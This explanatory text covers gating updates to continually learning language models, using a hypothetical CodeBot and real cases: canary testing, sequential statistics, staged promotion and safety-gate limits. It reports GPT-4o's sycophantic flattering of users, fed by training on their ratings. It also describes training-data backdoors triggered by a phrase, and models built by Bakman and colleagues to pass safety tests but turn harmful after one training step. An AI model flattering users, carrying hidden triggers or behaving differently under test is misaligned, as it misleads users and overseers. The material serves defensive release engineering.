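Sending a new version only a small share of traffic limits the damage it can do. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so it raises the overall failure rate by one percentage point. A rise that small can go unnoticed among other errors, so the operator has to record results separately for each version. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a preprint about language models in businesses, suggests a share of around 10%. Its live stage is meant to catch candidates that do well on a curated test set but worse on the unusual documents that customers submit.

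The canary run must also last long enough to cover the conditions the full service will face. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so an hour at 3 a.m., when traffic is low, is a poor test. Google advises running one canary at a time, using no more than about a dozen metrics, and measuring each over a period that matches the length of the run. An hourly error count is misleading for a 30-minute canary because it includes errors from before the canary began.

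Software can combine the measures into one score. Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* describes Kayenta, an open-source tool developed jointly with Netflix, which runs statistical tests on the chosen measures and gives the canary a single score. *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide for Spinnaker, a release system that works with Kayenta, suggests 95 as an initial pass mark. If the score were the percentage of measures passed, a CodeBot candidate that matched the incumbent on 19 of 20 measures but had stopped refusing malware requests would score 95 and pass. The guide recommends putting critical measures in their own group, and an operator should end the run if refusals fall, whatever the other measures show.

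Before the run starts, the operator sets stopping rules that define what result ends the run early, what result counts as a pass, and how long to wait for either. If a bad result triggers an alarm, the router automatically sends the canary's users back to the incumbent. This rollback is quick because the incumbent has been running all along. AWS's service monitors the new machines for a set "baking period" and shuts down the old ones only if no alarm goes off. The checklist in AWS's *Continuous deployment* also lists two alternatives to a rollback, which are replacing the model with a simple fixed rule and moving straight on to the next version. Moving to the next version is a poor choice for a safety fault because it replaces one doubtful candidate with another that has had less testing.

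Rollback changes which model answers the next request but does not undo earlier answers. Code that the canary wrote remains in users' projects, and its replies remain in the usage records and in users' conversations, where the incumbent will read them. The operator should label those conversations so that the learner does not train on a rejected candidate's output without anyone noticing.

Evidence that canaries work comes mostly from ordinary software. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich, who works at the navigation company Waze, and Chamley report Waze's estimate that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

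### Checking the results early without raising false alarms

Operators check a canary's results repeatedly so that they can stop a bad run quickly. This raises the false-alarm rate of an ordinary statistical test, because random variation can trigger an alarm at each check. A test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the operator runs it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. With ten evenly spaced checks of normally distributed data, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

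*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix kept repeating tests designed for a single use, then searched for the causes of faults that did not exist. Waiting for the planned end of the test avoids false alarms but leaves users with a broken version in the meantime. A sequential test requires stronger evidence at every look, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however often developers check.

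Their method compares whole distributions, because an average can stay the same while the worst cases get worse. Consider the time that CodeBot takes to answer. After n answers, the operator knows what share of them took less than one second, less than two seconds and so on. The true shares lie within some margin ε of the measured ones. For a single look, with a probability α of being wrong, the margin is

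ε = √( ln(2/α) / 2n ).

For a margin that holds at every look, Lindon and colleagues use a formula by Howard and Ramdas:

ε = 0.85 √( (ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n ),

where e is about 2.718. With 10,000 answers and α = 5%, the first formula gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points and the second gives 2.8. Permission to look at any time therefore doubles the margin, and an operator who wanted the original precision would need about four times as many answers. Against that, a severe fault shows up long before 10,000 answers, and the operator can act on it immediately.

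The canary and the control each get a margin of this kind. The run fails as soon as the two ranges stop overlapping at any point in the distribution, with the canary worse than the control. It passes when the data rule out any difference larger than a tolerance the developer has chosen. Without this passing rule, the test of a good candidate could go on forever, since no amount of data proves that two versions are exactly alike.

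In one case at Netflix, a new version of the player made films slower to start, and the sequential test detected the change after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped films from playing on several devices. The test found it in 11 seconds, while the older method would have taken at least 30 minutes. Detection this fast depends on a huge audience and on events that a machine can record without judgement. CodeBot's operator could expect similar speed for crashes and empty answers, but not for subtle errors in code, which take time to surface and need a grader.

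An operator can compare rarer events by counting them in both groups. The preprint *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops sequential tests for such counts. If both versions fail at the same rate, a canary with 1% of the traffic should account for about 1% of the failures, whether traffic is heavy or light. If five of the first 20 failures came from the canary, the operator would have very strong grounds to stop.

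### How long a canary takes to find a rare failure

No statistical method can detect a failure that has not yet happened. Suppose a candidate gives a dangerous answer to a fraction r of requests, independently of one another. The probability of seeing none in n requests is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

If a failure occurs in a fraction r of requests, the chance of seeing none in n requests is about e^(-rn). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to equal 0.05, so n = ln(20)/r, or about 3/r. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests takes about 300,000 requests to find. If CodeBot receives 10 million requests a day, a 1% canary handles 100,000 a day and takes three days to reach that number. For a failure that occurs once in a million requests, it needs about a month.

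If the operator releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, and spends all five hours on the canary, the candidate answers about 20,800 requests. The operator can expect to find only failures more frequent than 3 in 20,800, or about 1.4 in 10,000. A failure just below that rate would affect more than 1,000 requests a day after full release.

These figures are optimistic for the canary because they assume that someone recognises the failure. If the grader notices only half of the dangerous answers, the wait doubles from three days to six. One failure also does not show that the candidate is worse than the incumbent, which may sometimes fail too. Suppose the incumbent fails on one in 100,000 requests and the candidate on two. To tell them apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction, the operator needs about 1.6 million canary requests, or 16 days, even if it checks the results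 only once, at the end.

A larger canary is faster. With 10% of the traffic, CodeBot's operator would reach 300,000 requests in a little over seven hours. The expected number of dangerous answers is three, the same as with the smaller canary, so the larger share adds no expected harm from rare failures. Common faults, however, would reach ten times as many people before anyone could react. A shadow model that received copies of all CodeBot's traffic would process 300,000 requests in about 43 minutes without exposing anyone. Shadowing is therefore better for finding rare faults that are visible in the answer itself, provided that the operator can pay for the computing.

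Replaying old conversations can also miss rare failures because the sample is limited. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

### Anthropic's degraded answers in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that serve Claude made some of its answers worse, although its weights had not changed. The case still matters for update gates because the faults reached users despite Anthropic's usual checks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) lists these as benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and deployment to small canary groups first.

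The earliest fault began on 5 August, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

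A wrong setting on 25 August caused a different fault. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, and a few English-speaking users found Thai or Chinese characters in their answers. The remaining fault appeared when new code for choosing the next token, released at about the same time, exposed a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The bug sometimes excluded the most probable token. Whether this happened depended on how many requests the chip was processing together and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

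Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also noisy. If a fault affects 0.8% of answers and spoils half of those, the average score falls by 0.4 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for random variation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults occurred. Because the faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints did not seem to have a common cause.

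The postmortem does not separately explain why the canary groups raised no alarm, but the faults suggest some reasons. The routing error became serious only after a change to something else, more than three weeks after it began, so a canary that ended in early August could not have shown how serious it would become. If one router serves both groups, it can also send requests from both to the wrong servers, and the canary then looks no worse than the control. For this reason, Google recommends checking absolute limits as well as comparing the two groups. The compiler bug depended on load, and a lightly used canary group may not reproduce the load of the full service.

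Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that separate working from broken systems more reliably, and by adding a test for unexpected characters. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. An update gate therefore has to continue some of the canary's measurements after the candidate becomes the incumbent. The operator also needs to monitor the serving software, because a checkpoint that passed every test can give bad answers when something around it changes.

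### Harms that a canary does not show

Some harms do not appear in a canary's results, however many requests it answers. One example is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025, which had become sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and released it.

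Testing on more users would not have helped, because OpenAI judged the A/B test partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had added to the training rewards. A model that had learned to please people therefore did well in the test. A canary test that caught the problem would have avoided the full rollback, which took OpenAI about 24 hours once the model was serving everyone.

Other harms appear too late for a canary trial to detect. If CodeBot's candidate writes code with a subtle security hole, the user may accept it gratefully, and an attacker may find the hole six months later. The harm may also fall on someone who never used CodeBot, such as the victim of malware it helped write, whose experience won't appear in any measure of user satisfaction.

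Even a software bug can take longer to appear than a short canary run lasts. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it would discard the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug made it discard reasoning at every later turn as well, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the change had passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. After release, engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. A 30-minute canary could not have included any affected sessions. For changes that might make the model less capable, Anthropic now promises gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a new version runs for some time before it is released more widely.

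The 3/r calculation does not work for harms that someone triggers deliberately. Suppose an attacker plants examples in CodeBot's training data that teach it to insert a security hole whenever a request contains a certain phrase. Ordinary users never type the phrase, and the attacker can wait to use it until the candidate is in full service. During the canary run, r is then zero and 3/r is infinite, so no number of requests would reveal the harm. The operator has to look for such a trigger by examining the data that went into the update and having testers attack the candidate.

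## Staged promotion and the tests a candidate must pass

Written questions, copied requests and canary users reveal different faults in a candidate. In staged promotion, an operator uses them in a fixed order, and a candidate must pass each stage before moving to the next. Tests that use few resources and can't harm anyone come first, so a candidate with an obvious fault is rejected before it answers a real user.

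### From saved checkpoint to full service

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, a preprint by Wu and Xu (2026), describes a four-stage sequence that every change to the serving system goes through, including new weights, new software, new hardware and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

| Stage | Faults it can rule out | Faults that can remain |
|---|---|---|
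| Offline check of the saved checkpoint | Damaged files, failures on known questions | Failures on requests that nobody thought to write |
| Shadow traffic | Crashes and delays under real load, frequent faults visible in a single answer | Faults that depend on how users react |
| Canary | Common faults that users notice or software records | Rare, delayed or deliberately triggered harms |
| Full promotion, with continued checks | None in advance | Anything the continued checks don't measure |

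Before the offline check, the operator writes a contract. Each clause specifies something to measure, a limit, the kinds of request it covers and the response if the candidate violates the limit. The system only logs a minor violation. For a more serious one, it stops the promotion or diverts the affected requests to a safer configuration, and for the most serious, it returns all service to the reference version. CodeBot's operator might log slightly slower answers, divert questions about one programming language that the candidate handles badly, and reject any candidate that refuses fewer requests for malware. Diverting works only if the router can recognise the affected requests. It can easily identify a programming language, but it cannot tell a disguised request for malware from an ordinary request.

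During the canary run, the system combines the clauses into a health score,

h = 1 − max(measured value / limit),

where the maximum runs over all the clauses. If the worst measure stands at 80% of its limit, h is 0.2, and once any measure exceeds its limit, h is negative. The system promotes the candidate only if h stays at or above a chosen threshold for the whole canary period. Because the score depends on the worst measure, good results cannot hide a bad one.

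At promotion, the system records hashes of the weights, the serving software and the contract so that engineers can later trace a fault to whichever one changed. Every stage must test the same weights. If CodeBot's operator finds a fault during the canary run and retrains the model to fix it, the retrained model is a new candidate and must start again at the offline check.

Passing an offline test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a busy service, because processing requests in batches can change its output. Wu and Xu gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, 500 questions one at a time and then in batches of 50. With the same weights and numerical precision, the most likely first token of the answer changed on 1% of the questions. The chips add numbers in a different order when they process a batch, which changes the rounding.

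Such changes also cluster where the model's top two choices are close. When the researchers moved the model from a precise reference program to a faster one, the most likely first token changed on 7 of the 500 questions, or 1.4%. All seven were among the 39 questions on which two tokens had been almost equally likely, so the rate in that group was 17.9%. A 2% limit on the overall rate would not have detected this concentration. For CodeBot, the close cases could include requests on the border between security research and malware, where a small change can turn a refusal into an answer, so the operator should set separate limits for such requests.

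These measurements compare different software running the same weights, so they are good evidence that averages hide concentrated changes, but they don't test whether the four stages catch a harmful update. New weights also need a different contract. A software change should leave the model's behaviour the same, so every difference counts against it, but a weight update is meant to change behaviour. Its gate needs a test for the wanted change as well as limits on unwanted ones.

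### Three gates and their thresholds

Three preprints describe gates with specific thresholds. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) gates small factual edits to Qwen-2.5-7B. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) specifies a release gate for language models that learn from their own checked work. *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal—Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (Lim, Lee and Bang, 2026) gates models that forecast temperatures, pressures and flows in an experimental water loop that has the main parts of a nuclear reactor's cooling system. Both 2026 papers call the incumbent the "champion", and Lim and colleagues call a candidate a "challenger".

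| | Hoy and Celik | Schröder | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement required | None | Significantly more groups of tasks won than lost against the incumbent | Average error at least 0.02 below the incumbent's |
| Loss permitted | 7 points of accuracy, or 0.08 bits per token of confidence, or 0.7 bits per token of drift | 5 points on earlier releases' tests and 2 points on general tasks | None on five other measures |
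| Test material | Questions about earlier edits | Held-out tasks, earlier releases' tests and a frozen general set | Recent measurements and replayed older ones |
| Check of the served model | None | Agreement on at least 75% of up to eight tasks | Limits on implausible forecasts |
| If a candidate fails | The gate shrinks the edit or rejects it | The incumbent stays | The incumbent stays |

Schröder's test of improvement sorts related tasks into families. The candidate wins a family if it solves more of its tasks than the incumbent does and loses it if it solves fewer, and ties don't count. The candidate passes if a fair coin, flipped once per untied family, would produce at least that many wins no more than 5% of the time. With four untied families, even four wins are not enough, because a coin gives four heads in a row 6.25% of the time. With 15 families the candidate needs 12 wins, and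 with 25 it needs 18.

Schröder later added a rule that the candidate must also solve at least as many tasks in total as the incumbent. The gate excludes any attempt in which a model touched hidden test material. In one comparison, the candidate led by five families to three even though it had solved only 15 of 46 tasks and the original model had solved 21. The gate had excluded 19 of the candidate's attempts, which removed some of its losses, and 9 of the original's. The new rule counts excluded attempts as unsolved.

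Lim and colleagues require much less improvement. The 0.02 gain they ask for is less than 0.3% of their original model's average error on new operating conditions, which was 7.06. The stricter part of their gate rejects any candidate that gets worse in any of five other respects, including the largest errors and the share of forecasts outside the plausible range. They can compare models often because instruments show within ten seconds whether a forecast was right, whereas CodeBot's operator has no comparable way to check whether a piece of code is secure.

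Hoy and Celik test only for forgetting, so an edit that teaches the model nothing would pass. Their gate uses one of three measures, which the operator chooses:

- The loss of accuracy is the fall in the share of questions that the model answers correctly, as judged by another language model.
- The loss of confidence compares the probabilities that each model gives to the tokens of its own answers. A limit of 0.08 bits per token means that the edited model must remain about 95% as confident, since 2^(−0.08) ≈ 0.95.
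- Drift measures how far the edited model's probabilities have moved from those of the base model. At the limit of 0.7 bits, the edited model gives its own tokens, on a geometric average, about 1.6 times the probability that the base model gives them.

A model that becomes more confident in wrong answers easily passes on the confidence measure. Corrections and errors both change the model's probabilities, so the drift measure cannot be used to distinguish them.

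An edit in this system is a LoRA adapter AB that the operator merges into the weights W. If the edit exceeds its limit, the gate searches for the largest fraction α at which

W + αAB

stays within it, and rejects the edit if even a chosen minimum fraction does too much damage. This can save part of a useful edit. It also means that the gate tries several versions on the same questions until one passes, and such reuse weakens a test.

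A limit on how many percentage points a candidate's score may fall means little without the number of test questions. Schröder points out that on a set of 40 general questions, one lost answer lowers the score by 2.5 points, so a limit of 2 points allows no net loss. On a set of 200, the same limit allows a net loss of four answers. Hoy and Celik's limit of 7 points allows no net loss on a set of fewer than 15 questions.

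The retention test in Schröder's gate has a different weakness, which the preprint acknowledges. The test gives each new candidate tasks that the learner held out when it trained earlier releases. These tasks fairly sample a learned skill such as debugging, but held-out facts are ones the release never learned. If CodeBot studied the functions of a new library and the operator held out ten of them for testing, questions about those ten won't show whether it has forgotten the rest.

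The test of the served model is also weak. The serving system must agree with the gate-tested model on at least 75% of up to eight tasks. With eight tasks, this allows two disagreements, so a system with a fault that changes the outcome on a quarter of all tasks would pass about 68% of the time. The same test requires the server to report the hash of the candidate's adapter, which is a much better guard against serving the wrong file.

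The results of the three projects provide only limited evidence about their gates. Hoy and Celik ran 12 sequences of eight edits under each measure. The accuracy gate gave the largest cumulative gain, 0.397, while all three gates let the model drift by similar amounts. This suggests that a limit on drift cannot replace a test of the answers. But they ran each evaluation twice and reported the better run in their main results, which makes all the figures look better, and the main comparison does not include an ungated model.

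Lim and colleagues compared their gated systems with a model that never changed. The best gated version reduced the average error from 7.06 to 5.72 and made 13 promotions across its runs. In that version, language models diagnosed errors and recommended which kinds of candidate to train, while fixed rules decided each promotion. With the same rules but no language models, the error was 6.54. These results don't show that the language models helped, because they cover only two operating scenarios with three runs of each, and the ranges for the adaptive versions overlap.

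Schröder's main experiments used a simpler gate that accepted any net gain on 400 development tasks. It accepted all 24 candidates in two series of experiments. Two of them showed no improvement when a separate examiner program tested them on questions the learner never saw. These two had the smallest leads in their series on the development tasks, at 13 wins to 8 and 7 to 5. Requiring a significant lead would have rejected both, but it would also have rejected a candidate that led by 25 to 19 and then won 99 questions and lost 55 on the examiner's test.

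Even that larger margin needs careful interpretation. When Schröder retrained a model on identical data with different random numbers, one retrained copy and its original differed by 87 questions to 57. A significant win therefore shows which checkpoint did better on the test, which is what a gate has to decide, but not that the new data helped.

### Comparing with the incumbent and with an anchor

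Suppose CodeBot's incumbent refuses 95% of a fixed set of malware requests, and the gate lets a candidate score up to 0.5 percentage points lower than the incumbent. Each promoted candidate becomes the incumbent for the next comparison. If every candidate uses the full allowance, refusals fall to 94.5% after one promotion and 85% after 20. CodeBot then answers three times as many of the malware requests as it did at the start, even though every candidate passed the gate. At Cursor's fastest pace, 20 promotions would take just over four days.

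Write s₀ for the anchor's score, sₖ for the score of the k-th promoted version and d for the loss that the gate permits at each promotion. A comparison with the incumbent requires

sₖ ≥ sₖ₋₁ − d,

which guarantees only that sₙ ≥ s₀ − nd after n promotions. A comparison with an anchor requires

sₖ ≥ s₀ − D,

so the total loss can never exceed D, whatever the number of promotions. With D = 2, CodeBot can lose half a point at each of four promotions, and the gate rejects the fifth candidate that does so. The accumulated loss is also easier to detect. In a test of 1,000 requests, half a point is five answers, which chance can easily produce, while ten points is 100 answers.

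An anchor alone is not enough either. If CodeBot's score on programming problems has risen from 60 to 75 since launch, an anchor with D = 2 would accept a candidate that scores 58 and has lost all that progress. The gate should therefore apply both rules. Anchors are better suited to behaviour that should stay the same, such as refusing to write malware, than to knowledge of software libraries, where the correct answers change. Replacing an old anchor with a newer checkpoint restores the full allowance, so the new anchor should undergo the same evaluation as the original.

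The word "anchor" in a gate's description doesn't make clear what the gate compares. Hoy and Celik test accuracy on "anchor questions" about the edits made so far, so the set grows with every edit. They compare the edited model with a "base", but they don't specify in the main text whether this is the original model or the model after the latest merge. If it is the original, the permitted loss of accuracy is a limit on the total across all edits, whereas if it is the latest merged model, the same loss is permitted again with every edit.

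Schröder's general questions never change, but the score that candidates are compared against must stay fixed too. The gate's specification limits the drop to 2 points but doesn't specify which version's score the drop is measured from. If it were measured from the incumbent's, scores could fall by 40 points over 20 promotions.

Under the specification, a candidate can replace only the release it beat in the gate's comparison. Promotion moves a pointer from that release to the candidate, and the move fails if another release has gone into service since the comparison. Rollback moves the pointer back to the release from which the current one was trained.

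One of Schröder's experiments shows why a gate should compare candidates with the original model. A model with 27 billion weights trained on its own attempts at software, firmware and mechanical design tasks, and two successive candidates were promoted. Each had to score higher on average than the incumbent and fall no more than 20 points on any kind of task. When the original model was tested on the same tasks and serving software, the two promotions together showed no measured gain over it. The first promotion had relied partly on a test of the original model on older software, which had cut some of its attempts short. The original model also solved about nine in ten tasks, which left little room for improvement. The gate should therefore retest the original model and the incumbent alongside each candidate instead of reusing their old scores.

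Lim and colleagues compare each candidate with the current champion and permit no loss on their five extra measures. Losses can still accumulate over several promotions because the test data change from one comparison to the next. For example, a second version can beat the first on Monday's measurements, and a third can beat the second on Tuesday's, while the third does worse than the first on Monday's. Replaying older data in each test reduces this risk. After the experiment, the researchers ran the final models on all 8,343 stretches of data from the original training records. The average error had fallen from 2.91 to 1.96, although some individual quantities had become harder to predict. This comparison with an anchor was reassuring, but it was made too late to stop a promotion.

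### What one more gradient step can change

Both comparisons measure a candidate's present behaviour, so they give little information about the version that the learner will make from it next. Training changes a model in gradient steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error on some examples. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues prove that no test of a model's inputs and outputs can guarantee how it will behave after one more step, even if the evaluators can ask unlimited questions and the training examples are harmless.

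The reason is that different weights can produce identical answers. Take a network with only two weights, which computes

f(x) = w₂w₁x.

A model that multiplies its input by two weights, w₁ and w₂, returns the input unchanged when both weights are 1. It does the same when w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish the two versions. Suppose both are then trained for one step on a single example, in which the input 1 should give 2, using half the squared error and a step size of 0.1. Each weight changes in proportion to the other's size. In the first version, both weights become 1.1, and the output for the input 1 rises to 1.21. In the second, the weights become 10.01 and 1.1, and the output rises to about 11.

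Bakman and colleagues apply the same idea to large networks, where the weights form matrices. They replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The matrices A⁻¹ and A cancel, so every answer stays the same, but A changes the effect of the next training step. With enough surplus weights, one can choose A so that a training step on harmless data makes the network give a particular forbidden answer. The number of forbidden answers a network can hide this way can grow in proportion to its surplus weights.

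They also built such models another way, starting from Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, two small open language models. Their training rewarded safe answers from the current weights and harmful answers from the weights the model would have after one training step on 32 ordinary instructions. The altered Llama gave safe answers to 95.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard set, before that step and 8.5% after it. The unaltered Llama went from 97.5% to 97.3% after the same step.

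The results depended on the type of data and the size of the step. A step on other instructions from the same collection reduced the altered Llama's safe answers to 9.4%, and a step on a different collection reduced them to 22.3%. After a step on school mathematics problems, 92.3% of its answers were still safe. With a step one tenth as large, the researchers could not produce a model that passed the tests beforehand and failed them afterwards.

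The researchers created the fault on purpose and do not claim that ordinary training produces it, so this is evidence only that it is possible. Their altered models also don't match normal ones on every input, so a sufficiently thorough test might detect them. Ordinary models can also become less safe after an update. The unaltered Mistral's share of safe answers fell from 85.2% to 78.6% after a single step on the mathematics problems.

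The operator of an update gate therefore has to test the candidate after the update. Good results for the incumbent and careful inspection of the new training data cannot replace that test. The test must also come after the last change to the weights. If CodeBot's operator tests a candidate and then merges its adapter or quantizes it, users receive weights that nobody has tested. Bakman and colleagues cite several studies in which models misbehaved only after quantization, having been deliberately prepared to do so.

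The gate is still useful despite the proof, because the harmful behaviour is no longer hidden once the step has been taken, and ordinary questions can reveal it if they cover the right subject. A system that trains its served weights directly cannot run this check before users see the new behaviour. However, models may behave differently in tests than in use.

An operator can check how a candidate behaves after further training by briefly training a copy on typical data and testing the result. The trial should use the kinds of data the learner will actually train on, because a trial update on the mathematics problems would have made the altered Llama look safe.

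### GPT-4o's passed tests and its rollback in April 2025

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update after safety evaluations and favourable offline and A/B tests, even though some expert testers were uneasy about it. According to the company, the testers were mostly concerned about the model's tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in its release process measured it. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision. Schröder's gate treats any required test without a result as failed, but that rule would not have helped here because sycophancy was not on the list of required tests.

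The update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback and memory, and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they might have weakened the main training reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The combined candidate therefore needs to be tested even when each part has been approved separately, just as small changes to CodeBot can add up.

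The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from users' reactions and its own monitoring that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version of GPT-4o. The switch took time because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. An operator who keeps the earlier checkpoint therefore still needs a quick temporary measure for the hours before the rollback is complete.

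OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when an A/B test looks good. A mistaken warning from testers can therefore delay a good update. OpenAI also planned an optional trial phase in which volunteers would use a model before its release, and promised to announce even subtle updates.

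## How the gate's errors add up over many updates

OpenAI's release process made a false acceptance when it promoted a harmful candidate, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A gate can also make a false rejection by turning away a candidate that would have done no harm. Both errors matter more in a system that keeps learning, because every update is another chance for one to occur.

### From one update to a year of updates

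Suppose that 2% of CodeBot's candidates are harmful in some way and that the gate misses 5% of those. The chance that an update is both harmful and accepted is then 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. Call this chance q. If the updates are independent of one another, the probability of at least one false acceptance in n updates is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With one update a month, this comes to about 1.2% a year. An operator who releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, makes 1,752 updates a year, which raises the probability to about 83% even though the gate is equally good.

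Real gates probably don't make independent errors. A gate without a test for sycophancy will miss it every time, so false acceptances will tend to come in clusters. Clustering makes a year with no false acceptances more likely, but the years that do have them will have more on average. The overall average is nq whether or not the errors are independent, or 1.75 a year for the fast operator. For 12 updates, the probability of at least one false acceptance is at most 12 × 0.1% = 1.2%, however the errors depend on each other. For 1,752 updates, the same calculation gives 175%, which is above 100% and so doesn't limit the probability.

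To reduce the yearly risk to 1%, the fast operator would need a q of about 1 in 174,000. If 2% of candidates were still harmful, the gate could miss only about one harmful candidate in 3,500. By the 3/r rule for rare failures, demonstrating that miss rate would require testing the gate on more than 10,000 deliberately harmful candidates, and it would have to catch every one.

A false rejection usually does less harm, because the learner can train on the same corrections again. If the gate rejects 10% of harmless candidates, CodeBot loses about 170 updates a year, but the next candidate relearns most of what each one contained. Retrying can also let harmful candidates through. If one has a 5% chance of passing each test and the operator keeps resubmitting it with trivial changes, it will more likely than not pass within 14 attempts.

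### Bounded risk and unlimited improvement

An operator could make the gate stricter as updates accumulate, so that the total risk stays finite. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a preprint from March, asks whether such a gate can go on accepting improvements. Write δₙ for the probability that the gate accepts update n if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) for the probability that it accepts update n if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

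δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … < ∞, and
TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … = ∞.

The first condition gives the system some chance of never accepting an unsafe update. The second rules out a gate that stays safe by rejecting everything. δ applies only to unsafe updates, so it is 5% for CodeBot's gate, while q is 0.1%. Any constant δ above zero eventually breaks the first condition, so δ has to shrink quickly enough to meet it. The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … shrink too slowly, so their sum grows without limit, while the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

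Scrivens proves that a gate cannot meet both conditions if it classifies updates by features that overlap between safe and unsafe ones, and if δₙ shrinks at least as fast as c/nᵖ for some p greater than 1. The proof rests on a standard inequality,

TPRₙ ≤ C δₙ^β,

in which C and β depend on how easily the gate can tell the two kinds of update apart, and β is less than 1. A gate that becomes stricter towards unsafe updates must therefore also become stricter towards safe ones. Suppose the gate gives each candidate a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe candidates follow two bell curves whose centres lie one standard deviation apart. Then C is about 2.7 and β can be 2/3. If the operator sets δₙ = 0.1/n², TPRₙ is at most 0.59/n^(4/3), and these limits add up to about 2.1. Even if every candidate were safe, the gate would be expected to accept only about two of them, however long the system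 ran.

Under the overlap assumption, some unsafe updates can produce any test result that safe updates can, so no test result proves that an update is safe. This seems realistic for a language model, since a candidate can refuse every malware request in the test and still do harm in other ways.

Scrivens also states an exception. Some sequences, such as 1/(n ln² n), have a finite sum but shrink so slowly that the best possible classifier can meet both conditions. The impossibility therefore doesn't cover every way of limiting risk. A second theorem, for a finite number of updates, does cover these slow schedules. If a gate makes N decisions and its δs add up to B, the largest possible sum of its TPRs is

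N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ),

where Δ is the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For a million updates, with B = 1 and Δ = 1, the limit is about 87. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a verifier, a gate that accepts an update only when it can prove the update safe. The same formula gives about 21 for CodeBot's 1,752 updates.

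The contrast between 87 and 500,000 depends heavily on the chosen values. The figure of 500,000 assumes that the verifier can prove half of all safe updates safe, and the figure of 87 assumes that safe and unsafe candidates are hard to tell apart (Δ = 1). With Δ = 5, the formula gives the classifier about 597,000 acceptances, more than the verifier. An operator can increase Δ by testing each candidate on more questions, at least for faults that the questions can reveal. Scrivens's main theorem assumes that the two distributions are fixed, and its extension to changing distributions still requires a limit on how distinguishable they become. The impossibility result may therefore not apply to an operator who keeps lengthening the test.

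### Eighteen classifiers and a ball of safe weights

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), a companion preprint, tests the theory on a network with 240 weights that steers a simulated robot between three round obstacles. A version is unsafe if the robot's centre enters an obstacle. Random changes to the weights stand in for updates, and about 19% of changes to a safe version leave it safe. A full simulation shows whether a version is safe, but the gates have to predict this without running one.

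None of the 18 classifiers met both conditions. Three were purpose-built gates that each judged 500 updates. The first never changed, and it accepted 37% of unsafe updates and 42% of safe ones, so it could barely tell them apart. The second retrained every 50 steps and soon rejected everything. The third accepted 9% of unsafe updates but only 5% of safe ones. The other 15 were standard classifiers trained on 1,000 examples. One of these, a deep network, classified all its training examples correctly, yet its false acceptance rates over 200 new updates added up to 52.

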